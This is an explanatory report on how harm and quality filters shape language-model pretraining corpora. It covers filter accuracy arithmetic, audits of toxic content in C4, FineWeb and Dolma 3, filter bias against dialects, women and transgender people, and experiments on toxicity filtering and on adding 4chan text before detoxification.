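Quality classifiers can also give well-written pages low scores because their subject is unpleasant. Reflection AI tested several classifiers on a small set of deliberately difficult pages, including well-written documents on taboo subjects. It reports AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen good page higher than a randomly chosen bad one. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which rates educational value, got 0.52, barely better than chance, and Reflection AI's own got 0.91. The company picked the pages and decided which were good, so the gap probably overstates its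 classifier's advantage. Still, FineWeb-Edu's result suggests that educational value is a poor general measure of quality.

The last step sets the data mixture, the shares of the corpus that come from each source and topic. For Dolma 3, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicts test results from the shares, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted results. Web pages make up 76.1% of the final corpus, academic PDFs 13.6% and code 6.9%. The method greatly increased the weight of web pages on science and software. The tests cover question answering, mathematics and code, so the share of harmful text changes only as a side effect.

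Within each web topic, the team discards the 40% of text with the lowest quality scores and repeats the best text up to seven times. A persuasive article full of false health advice could appear seven times in the corpus if it gets a top score. A forum thread with typos and short replies would more likely be discarded.

### Four kinds of harm filter

Developers usually filter out harmful content before they set the data mixture. The original Dolma corpus had a toxicity filter, but the web pipeline in *Olmo 3* has no such step and relies on the address blocklist and quality selection. Its closest equivalent for the text itself is a topic label for adult content. On a test sample, 89% of the pages with this label were adult content, but the classifier found only 57.5% of the adult pages. Dropping every labeled page would still have left in more than 40% of the adult pages.

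Two measures describe how well a harm filter works. Recall is the share of harmful documents it removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are harmful.

A **word list** is the simplest kind. The developer drops every document that contains a listed term, as Google did for C4, an older and widely used web corpus. Word lists are fast and anyone can inspect them, but listed words also appear in harmless text. When Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched German web text for "halt die Fresse" (roughly "shut your face"), the top results included a joke encyclopaedia and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it. *mOSCAR* (2024), which presents a multilingual corpus, reports a manual check of 1,000 documents that its word lists had removed in English and another 1,000 in French. The check found 568 with toxic content, which is 28% of the documents if the count covers both languages,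 or 57% if it covers only one. In the forum thread, a word list might flag the insult, but it would miss the trick for fooling a doctor, which needs no rude words.

A **fast n-gram classifier** learns a weight for each word and short run of words from labelled examples. In its simplest form, the probability that a document is harmful is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w))

where w is the average weight of the words and runs in the document and b is a constant. This is cheap enough for billions of documents. *Mangosteen* (2025), a Thai corpus, uses two such classifiers, one for adult content and one for gambling. The averaging has a cost, though: one vicious reply in a long and friendly thread barely changes w.

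An **embedding classifier** uses a neural network to turn a passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that reflects the passage's meaning. A small classifier then scores the passage from those numbers, so two passages can get similar scores even if they share few words. The FineWeb-Edu classifier works this way, and running it over FineWeb took 6,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

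In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) built a similar filter for harm, called HarmFormer, by training all 149 million parameters of a network on 253,000 web pages. It distinguishes toxic pages, which promote harm, from topical ones, which discuss it, such as news reports and pages on suicide prevention. HarmFormer does well on sexual content, with a precision of 92% and a recall of 88%, but poorly on hate and violence, with 59% and 44%. Many of its errors are on news reports that quote hateful statements. It also processes at most 1,024 tokens, so it could miss a harmful reply near the end of a long thread.

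A **large language model** can score documents against written definitions of harm. Mendu and colleagues tested a GPT-4o prompt on 491 pages that two experts had labelled. It reached 87% precision and 79% recall, compared with 80% and 51% for Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. With the same prompt, the smaller model Gemma 2 27B had a recall of only 23%, so a prompt that works with one model may miss most harmful pages with another.

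The Dolma 3 team uses language models in this way to remove private information, though only from its PDFs. A name and an employer are harmless on a conference paper but not on a bank statement, so one model checks the first page for personal details and a second identifies the type of document. The team removes documents that contain personal details and are of a type people do not normally publish. This removed 4.9% of about 156 million PDFs. Doing the same for 9.7 billion web pages would take far more computing power.

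Developers often compromise by having a large model label a sample and training a smaller classifier on those labels. The classifier also learns the large model's mistakes. HarmFormer's overall recall of 81% is measured against GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o found only 79% of the pages that the experts called toxic. If the two models' errors are unrelated, HarmFormer would catch about 64% of the pages that the experts would call toxic (0.79 × 0.81), plus a few that GPT-4o missed.

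### The arithmetic of rare harm

When harmful documents are rare, most of the documents that even a good filter removes are harmless. If 2% of 1,000,000 documents are harmful, a filter with 90% recall removes 18,000 of the 20,000 harmful documents and leaves 2,000. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it also removes 49,000 of the 980,000 harmless documents. Only 27% of the 67,000 removed documents are harmful.

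The filter still cuts the harmful share of the corpus from 2% to 0.21%. But on Dolma 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated documents, a filter with the same error rates would remove about 475 million harmless documents and leave 19 million harmful ones.

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a document goes. To see what moving it does, suppose that the scores of harmful and harmless documents each follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the curves are just far enough apart to allow the 90% and 5% above. The other possible thresholds then follow:

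| Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful removed | Harmless removed | Harmful left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 0.1% | 8,600 | 980 | 11,400 | 90% |
| 73% | 1% | 14,600 | 9,800 | 5,400 | 60% |
| 90% | 5% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 2,000 | 27% |
| 95% | 10% | 19,000 | 98,000 | 1,000 | 16% |
| 99% | 27% | 19,800 | 264,600 | 200 | 7% |

The last few harmful documents are by far the hardest to remove without also losing harmless ones. Raising recall from 90% to 95% removes 49 harmless documents for each extra harmful one, and raising it from 95% to 99% removes 208. How high to set recall depends on the harm. Losing a quarter of the corpus might conceivably be worth it to remove instructions that could help someone make a weapon, but plainly not to remove rude language. Even for weapons instructions, a developer would do better to build a more accurate filter.

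A developer can improve accuracy by running a slow, thorough filter on only the documents that a fast one has flagged. Suppose the second filter confirms 95% of the 18,000 harmful documents flagged and wrongly confirms 10% of the 49,000 harmless ones. The developer then removes 17,100 harmful and 4,900 harmless documents, for a precision of 78%. The second filter cannot recover the 2,000 harmful documents that the first one missed, so the first filter's threshold has to be low.

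Filtering is less precise for rarer kinds of harm. If only 0.2% of the documents are harmful, the original filter removes 1,800 harmful documents and 49,900 harmless ones, so its precision drops to 3.5%.

### What remains in filtered corpora

In the most detailed recent audit, Mendu and colleagues ran their GPT-4o prompt on a million pages each from raw Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The table gives the share of pages that GPT-4o labelled toxic. A page can belong to more than one category.

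| Category | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ideological harm, such as misinformation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activity | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Any toxic content | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical pages, for comparison | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

FineWeb's filters hardly changed the toxic share, but they did change its composition. Sexual content fell by more than half, most likely because of the address blocklist, while self-inflicted harm nearly doubled. Nearly all of the toxic pages in that category deal with extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts, and such pages are often long, grammatical articles that pass rules on length and symbols. The amount of toxic text still fell a great deal, since FineWeb discards most of the crawl. But a model learns from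 the proportions of its corpus, as the arithmetic of the next-token loss showed, and the toxic proportion stayed about the same.

The share of topical pages tripled because the quality rules drop shopping pages and keep news and health articles. A harm filter applied to FineWeb would therefore need to keep more than two pages about harm for every page it removes.

C4 has about half as much toxic content as FineWeb. C4's word list is a likely explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because C4 also comes from a single 2019 crawl and was filtered by different rules throughout. Mendu and colleagues say both corpora used a keyword filter, but Penedo and colleagues describe only a blocklist of adult sites for FineWeb.

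These percentages depend heavily on the definition and the detector. Altemir Marinas and colleagues cite a 2021 audit by Luccioni and Viviano that found hate speech on 2–6% of Common Crawl pages, at least ten times the 0.2% in the table. The prompt's 87% precision comes from a test set with many harmful pages, and it is probably lower on random web pages, where toxic ones are rare.

For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran a safety classifier over a 500-billion-token sample of Dolma 3, rating each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Documents that scored 3 or more contained 5.5% of the tokens. The share that is really harmful may be well below this, because false alarms can easily outnumber real cases when harm is rare. The figure also counts tokens rather than pages, so it cannot be compared directly with the table.

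Altemir Marinas and colleagues indexed 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German web text to make the whole corpus searchable, and most searches took well under a second. A search can establish whether a particular slur or hoax is in the corpus, which a sample of a million pages cannot. It does not measure how common harmful content is, because a search for an insult also returns harmless uses of the word.

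### What developers disclose

Outsiders could run these audits because the corpora are open. For commercial models, they have to rely on what the developer chooses to publish, and most of that concerns quality. Reflection AI, for instance, reports that removing near-duplicates cut Beam's English web data from 111.0 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion, rule-based checks cut it to 19.5 trillion, and quality classifiers cut it to 9.7 trillion. The company also reports filtering out sexual and similar "not safe for work" content and scrubbing sensitive personal information, but it gives no thresholds, error rates or counts for these filters. It leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work, which suggests that Beam's corpus had no special filter for, say, weapons instructions.

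Cohere's *Command A* (2025), about a model for businesses, is even briefer. Its description of the pretraining data mentions "heuristic filtering for safety and quality" but does not say what the heuristics were.

The law requires somewhat more. Besides the size bands, the EU's 2025 template for the training-content summaries required by Article 53 of its AI Act has a field for the measures a developer took to avoid or remove illegal content, such as blocklists, keywords or classifiers, though a general description is enough. California's AB 2013, enacted in 2024 with a deadline of 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems released since 2022 to post a summary of their datasets that covers, among other things, whether they cleaned or modified the data and why.

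A developer can comply with both laws by stating that it used classifiers to remove harmful material. Neither law requires the developer to publish a threshold, a false-positive rate or an estimate of what the filters missed. In the worked example above, a developer could give the same description of the filter that removed 980 harmless documents and the one that removed 264,600.

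## What harm filters miss and whose text they remove

When harmful text is rare, most of what a harm filter removes is harmless. Filters are more likely to remove harmless text if it is written in a minority dialect, and some are also more likely to remove text about women or transgender people. Filters also miss kinds of harm they weren't designed to catch.

### How labels make a filter biased

A toxicity classifier learns which words tend to occur in examples labelled toxic, even if the words themselves are harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of 10,000 training comments are toxic, and that the word "gay" appears in 60 toxic comments and 40 harmless ones. A comment with the word is then toxic 60% of the time, compared with 9.5% for a comment without it. A classifier that used only this word would flag all 100 comments. It would also flag web pages containing the word, where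 a much larger share of the mentions may be harmless. Real classifiers weigh other words too, but the word "gay" still moves harmless text closer to the threshold for being flagged.

A lot of abuse is aimed at minorities, so the words for them turn up in toxic examples. Xu, Pathak and colleagues call this sampling bias in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). They distinguish it from annotation bias, where the labels are wrong. Their main case is African American English, a group of dialects with their own grammar ("he running" for "he is running"). Crowdworkers who don't know it often misjudge it as toxic. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive.

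Annotators' racist beliefs seem to explain little of their tendency to rate posts in African American English as racist. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), the correlation between the two was only 0.089, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

Swearing matters more than neutral mentions of identity. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied 86,000 tweets whose annotators had seen only the text, without the profile or conversation. Swear words correlated with the toxic label at 0.67, compared with 0.04 for neutral identity words such as "gay" and "Muslim". A classifier trained on these tweets classified 94% of the test tweets correctly, but it flagged 65% of the harmless tweets that contained swear words and 10% of those with neutral identity words.

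### Early evidence from C4 and GPT-2

In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues showed that the word list used to filter Google's C4 corpus disproportionately removed text in African American English. According to counts in *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), the list removed about 8% of all documents, but 37% of those that a dialect classifier had assigned to African American English, reducing their number from 447,032 to 280,604.

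The dialect classifier is the weak point here. Three native speakers checked a sample and found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents where the classifier was least confident, but only 23% where it was most confident. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so some of the 37% is junk whose removal is no loss.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, scored C4 with Perspective API, removed the documents above a threshold, and trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on the rest. Filtering made the models worse at predicting tweets, and the loss rose more for African American English than for white-aligned English. The model trained without filtering was already worse at predicting African American English, with a loss of 5.53 per token against 4.77 for white-aligned English.

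The bias also distorted the evaluation. Welbl and colleagues gave the most strictly filtered model tweets in both dialects to continue. Perspective classified at least one of 25 continuations as toxic for 22% of the tweets in African American English and 14% of the others. Human raters found no such gap. Their average toxicity scores were 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors about as large as the scores. In a related test, 30% of this model's outputs that Perspective classified as toxic contained the word "gay". A developer who relied on the classifier alone would have kept filtering to remove toxicity that was mostly absent.

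Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they made an already trained GPT-2 less toxic, without filtering its pretraining corpus. They tested four methods, including fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. One method, which steers the model away from toxic text as it writes, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. All four methods relied on labelled toxicity data, which is the likely source of the bias.

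### Whose writing counts as high quality

Quality classifiers can also exclude people's writing, even though they aren't trained on toxicity labels. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI described for GPT-3, which scores web pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. They ran it on articles from American high school newspapers and compared each school's average score with data about its area.

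Schools in cities, in richer areas and in places with more graduates scored higher. Each effect was modest, but they add up. Scores rose by 1 percentage point with each doubling of local house prices, each 17-point increase in the share of adults with college degrees, and each 14-point increase in the share of people living in urban areas. By these estimates, a school in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and homes cost $600,000 would score about 11 points higher than one in an entirely rural county where 20% have degrees and homes cost $150,000. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

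Subject matter had a much larger effect. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. The filter also gave reliable and unreliable news sites similar scores, so a high score did not indicate accuracy.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to ten quality and language filters and 10.3 million websites, using the site owners' descriptions of themselves. One classifier favoured pages like those that Reddit users link to. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages eliminated 31% of home inspectors' pages. When the team kept only the highest-scoring tenth, 43% of game developers' pages remained. Several filters also gave low scores to English-language pages from Asia. One language identifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because some pages mixed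 languages and partly because it mistook foreign names for foreign text.

The filters did not always favour the powerful. Pages by individuals did better than pages by organisations under nearly all the filters, and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its pages' scores. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower, but the effect was small.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages in African American English and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen gave lower scores to African American English. The pages in that dialect were about a third shorter on average, and quality filters tend to score long documents higher, so length may account for part of the gap. The dialect made up about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. A lower share is expected there because the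 filter selects for school lessons, and schools rarely teach in the dialect.

Classifiers that imitate a language model's ratings also remove some groups' text more than others'. *QuRating* (2024) reports that selecting for educational value suppressed pages associated with bands, DJs and drummers, and that selecting for writing style suppressed those associated with YouTubers and hackers.

### Seven filters on the same web pages

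In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, a benchmark presented at the AAAI conference, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English documents from Common Crawl. They searched for names of people with a Wikipedia page, looked up each person's gender and origin, and counted the mentions that each filter would remove. They use "post-colonial" to describe people from former colonies and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

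| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (sexual terms) | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list (slurs) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
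| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers mostly removed women at higher rates than men, while the quality classifiers did the opposite. Origin had no consistent effect. Among the Western women removed as harmful, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the unfiltered text, so much of the gender gap probably comes from pornography, which many developers want to remove anyway. Strangely, the HateBase list's five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white".

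These filters also change the balance of the corpus very little. Before filtering, Western men accounted for two thirds of all mentions and Western women for 17.3%. The Shutterstock list, the harm filter that removed the most, would reduce the women's share to 17.0%. The imbalance already on the web is much larger than any the harm filters add, at least for people famous enough to have a Wikipedia page.

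Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested whether quality filters remove harmful text. The classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the harm filters had flagged, which raised the flagged share by about a quarter. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of the flagged ones. But FineWeb-Edu's classifier seems to reduce abusive text, so the effect depends on how a developer defines quality.

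The choice of harm filter matters because different filters flag different text. Of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged, profanity-check flagged only 36%. Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and corpora, and found that developers had become less open about their filters and more reliant on safety measures applied after pretraining.

### The June 2026 audit

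In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) looked at ordinary mentions of gender and origin as well as famous names. They ran four pretraining filters and three guardrails on sentences from 102,727 English documents in Common Crawl. Three of the filters, the Shutterstock and HateBase lists and Dolma's classifier, also appear in the AAAI benchmark. The fourth, HateBERT, is a neural network trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, a research model.

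The table shows the percentage of mentions in each group that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| HateBase word list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
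| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

The sexual-word list and all three guardrails flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. The other three filters did not, so the paper's conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups is too broad. Two of the guardrails also flagged mentions of non-binary people somewhat less often than mentions of men.

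The differences between regions were even larger. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of Central American mentions and 6.5% of Western European ones, and the sexual-word list flagged 99.3% of the Central American mentions. Rates that close to 100% seem more likely to come from a batch of repetitive adult or spam pages than from ordinary writing about Guatemala. The regional comparison covers only 9,975 sentences across 17 regions.

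Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated the rates in the table within 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The rates therefore don't measure the chance that a filter removes a typical sentence about a transgender person. If the filters together flagged 1% of all sentences about transgender people and 2% of those about cisgender people, the sexual-word list would remove 0.77% of the first group and 0.97% of the second, which reverses the order in the table.

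The published figures do not quite fit that description either. The four filters' rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77%. If every sentence had a flag, they would add up to at least 100%, so the calculation must have included some unflagged sentences. The audit is good evidence that these systems respond differently to different groups, but it gives a poor estimate of how much text each group loses.

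#### Harm that the filters missed

The team also ran the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of them (about 1.5% to 4.2%) as unsafe. Over two thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe classifications were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters covers. Qwen3Guard's largest categories were non-violent crime and politically sensitive topics. One sentence that passed every filter advertised cannabis sweets.

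Three of the filters appear to have missed text they are supposed to catch. MD-Judge classed 2,948 unflagged sentences as toxic or as demeaning to a group. But a guardrail's verdict is weak evidence of harm, because guardrails are built to check conversations and human annotators disagreed with most of the verdicts they reviewed.

#### What the annotators would have kept

Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those a guardrail had flagged. If the students were right, the filters' precision on this sample was 11.5%.

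The students' most common reason for keeping a sentence that a filter had flagged was that it contained practical information. Dolma's classifier, for example, flagged a description of how doctors examine warts. Other reasons included that a sentence expressed a political viewpoint or represented a group. The students would also have removed some sentences that every filter had passed, such as an advertisement for webcam sex shows. But one student wanted to keep an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented, a decision many developers would disagree with.

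The 88.5% figure probably overstates how much of the text removed by the filters is harmless. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, and a sentence that only one system flags is more likely to be a false alarm than one they all flag. The researchers also asked the students to weigh the harm of removing a sentence against the harm of keeping it, which may have encouraged them to keep more.

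The students agreed with each other on 85% of their judgements, but chance alone would produce much of that, since both usually chose to keep the sentence. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two annotators' kappa was 0.46, which implies that they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. The result supports the claim that these filters remove a lot of text that reasonable people would keep. But it comes from only two annotators and 500 English sentences, so the exact percentage should not be applied to other corpora.

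### Relabelling the training data

The most direct remedy is to correct the labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recounts that when Sap and colleagues told annotators the likely dialect of each tweet, the annotators became significantly less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that such information can sometimes reinforce annotators' prejudices instead.

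Zhou and colleagues automated the idea by using GPT-3 to translate tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a tweet had a toxic label but the classifier considered its translation harmless, they changed the label to harmless. They then retrained the classifier on the new labels. This reduced dialect bias more than the other methods they tried, but it lowered F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by about one point. They describe the method as a proof of concept, and it depends on the translation keeping the meaning. If GPT-3 softened an insult, the method would replace a correct label with a wrong one.

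Removing suspect training examples was less reliable. Some of the smaller datasets that Zhou and colleagues selected had much weaker links between identity words and toxicity, but classifiers trained on them still picked up biases. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) kept the labels but penalised a classifier during training for learning features that reveal the dialect. They report far fewer false alarms on African American English with little loss of accuracy.

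### Thresholds, stronger models and word lists

A developer could also set a separate threshold for each group. Suppose the filter in the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, scores harmless text in some dialect half a standard deviation higher than other harmless text. It would wrongly remove 12.6% of the harmless text in that dialect. Raising the threshold for the dialect by half a standard deviation brings that rate back to 5%. If harmful text in the dialect also scores half a standard deviation higher, recall is still 90%. If it scores the same as other harmful text, recall for the dialect drops to 78%.

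Some evidence supports setting separate thresholds by language. *propella-1* (2026) found that the same processing pipeline produced text of quite different quality in six European languages, and argues that a single threshold would be too strict for some and too lenient for others. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that classifiers derived from English ones performed well, but that scores shifted in languages outside the training data. Setting thresholds by dialect is harder because the developer must first identify the dialect. The tool that Deas and colleagues used was wrong about more than half of the documents their annotators checked, so dialect thresholds based on it would often apply to the wrong text.

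Sending borderline text to a stronger model should reduce errors overall, since GPT-4o was much better than Perspective at finding the pages that experts considered toxic. But it may not reduce bias, because the three guardrails in the June 2026 audit had a gap between transgender and cisgender mentions that Dolma's far smaller classifier did not have. A developer would need to measure the stronger model's errors for each group before using its labels in place of the first model's.

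In the AAAI benchmark, switching from the Shutterstock word list to Dolma's classifier would cut the share of mentions removed from 4.2% to 0.9% for Western women and from 2.3% to 0.3% for Western men. However, the ratio of women's to men's removal rates would rise from 1.8 to 3. Perspective had the smallest gap, with a ratio of 1.2, but it flagged only 459 sentences, compared with 2,649 for Dolma's classifier. Some of its apparent fairness may come from removing very little.

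## What deleting harmful text does to a language model

Experiments on deleting harmful text have produced results that seem to conflict, possibly because they dealt with different kinds of harm. Removing text about dangerous biology before pretraining produced models that knew little about the subject and were slow to learn it later. Removing abusive text made models write less abuse but also made them worse at recognising it. One group found that adding abusive text to the corpus made a model easier to detoxify afterwards.

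### Toxicity and quality filters in 2023

The largest early set of experiments comes from Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, small by current standards, on different versions of C4 (without its usual word-list filter) and the Pile (a collection of 22 text sources). They filtered for toxicity at five thresholds using Perspective API, as Welbl and colleagues did.

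They then tested each model's toxic generation with RealToxicityPrompts. To test toxicity detection, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and checked whether it could pick out offensive or hateful posts. The table shows the results for C4, with detection averaged over four test sets.

| Documents removed | Text left | Detection | Toxic generation, harmless prompts | Toxic generation, toxic prompts |
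|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | 90.1 | 49.6 | 87.8 |
| None | 100% | 88.9 | 41.8 | 84.6 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 88.1 | 40.3 | 81.1 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 87.5 | 34.8 | 71.3 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | 87.3 | 30.0 | 65.2 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 84.3 | 19.8 | 55.0 |

The strictest filter more than halved toxic generation after harmless prompts and lowered detection by about 4.5 points. Most of the drop in detection came from two deliberately difficult test sets, where scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. The smaller differences in the table may be noise, since Longpre and colleagues give two sets of results for unfiltered C4 that differ by almost 2 points on one test.

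The strictest filter also discarded 39% of the text. This loss of data is probably not the main reason detection dropped, because a quality filter that discarded 54% of C4 slightly improved detection.

The quality filter also made the models more toxic. Toxic generation after harmless prompts rose from 41.8 to between 44 and 46, depending on the threshold. Part of the reason may be that the filter favoured text resembling Wikipedia and books. The books in the Pile had high quality scores but also the most profanity and sexual content of any source. This cannot fully explain the increase, because toxic generation also rose, to 44.3, when the team reversed the filter and removed the highest-scoring text.

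Longpre and colleagues advised developers to pretrain models in a way that protects their ability to recognise toxicity, and to deal with toxic output by other means.

### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They pretrained models of about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and the team trained two models for each share.

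Their reasoning depends on how a model stores what it has learned. At each layer, the model turns a text into a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. A property such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in this space, so the further a point lies in that direction, the more toxic the text. Models represent far more properties than they have dimensions, and the directions therefore overlap. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement and define it for property i as

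E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other properties j

where each v is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

Suppose a model fits three directions into a plane. If they are evenly spaced, 60° apart, each has an entanglement of cos 60°, or 0.5. If two are only 10° apart and the third is almost at right angles to both, the third has an entanglement of about 0.09 and the other two about 0.98. Entanglement matters when a developer pushes a model away from toxicity. If the toxic direction has an entanglement of 0.5, every push also moves the model half as far along some other direction, which might relate to medicine or slang.

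The team hypothesized that a property gets a cleaner direction if it appears more often in training. In a tiny model with four dimensions and 12 kinds of sequence to learn, the rarest kinds were the most entangled, and adding examples of them reduced the overlap.

The team measured entanglement only indirectly in the billion-parameter models. It trained a probe for each of a model's 384 attention heads (components that combine information from different parts of a text). A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal numbers whether a text is toxic. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none. That gain is small, and an accurate probe does not prove that the toxic direction overlaps less with others. But the 4chan model also had more heads with unusually accurate probes,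 which is useful because the next step adjusts only the 30 heads whose probes are most accurate.

#### Detoxifying the models

In that step, called steering, the software shifts the numbers in the chosen heads away from the toxic direction each time the model produces a token. The team also tried simply instructing the model to be respectful and unbiased. The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and loss is measured on ordinary web text. Lower is better for both. ToxiGen is a set of texts about 13 demographic groups, and RTP stands for RealToxicityPrompts.

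| Treatment | C4 only: ToxiGen | C4 only: RTP | C4 only: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

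Without treatment, the 4chan model was much more toxic than the clean model, as expected from the next-token account. After any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the clean model. At other shares of 4chan text, toxicity without treatment rose with the share up to 20%. With steering, toxicity fell until the share reached 10%, then rose but stayed below that of the clean model.

The 2.6 in the bottom row is less impressive than it looks, because strong steering also made the 4chan model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, an 84% increase in perplexity. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one make a fairer comparison, because they gave similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). With those treatments, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).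 The team had trained its probes on ToxiGen texts, which may have made steering work better on that test.

The results with ordinary post-training are more relevant to platforms. Li and colleagues tried both fine-tuning on good answers and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers.

| 4chan share | Fine-tuning: ToxiGen | Fine-tuning: RTP | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RTP |
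|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

The 4chan text made little difference to fine-tuning but a large one to DPO, with almost no change in loss. The DPO results and the effect of the plain instruction are the best evidence for the team's claim because neither depends on the probes.

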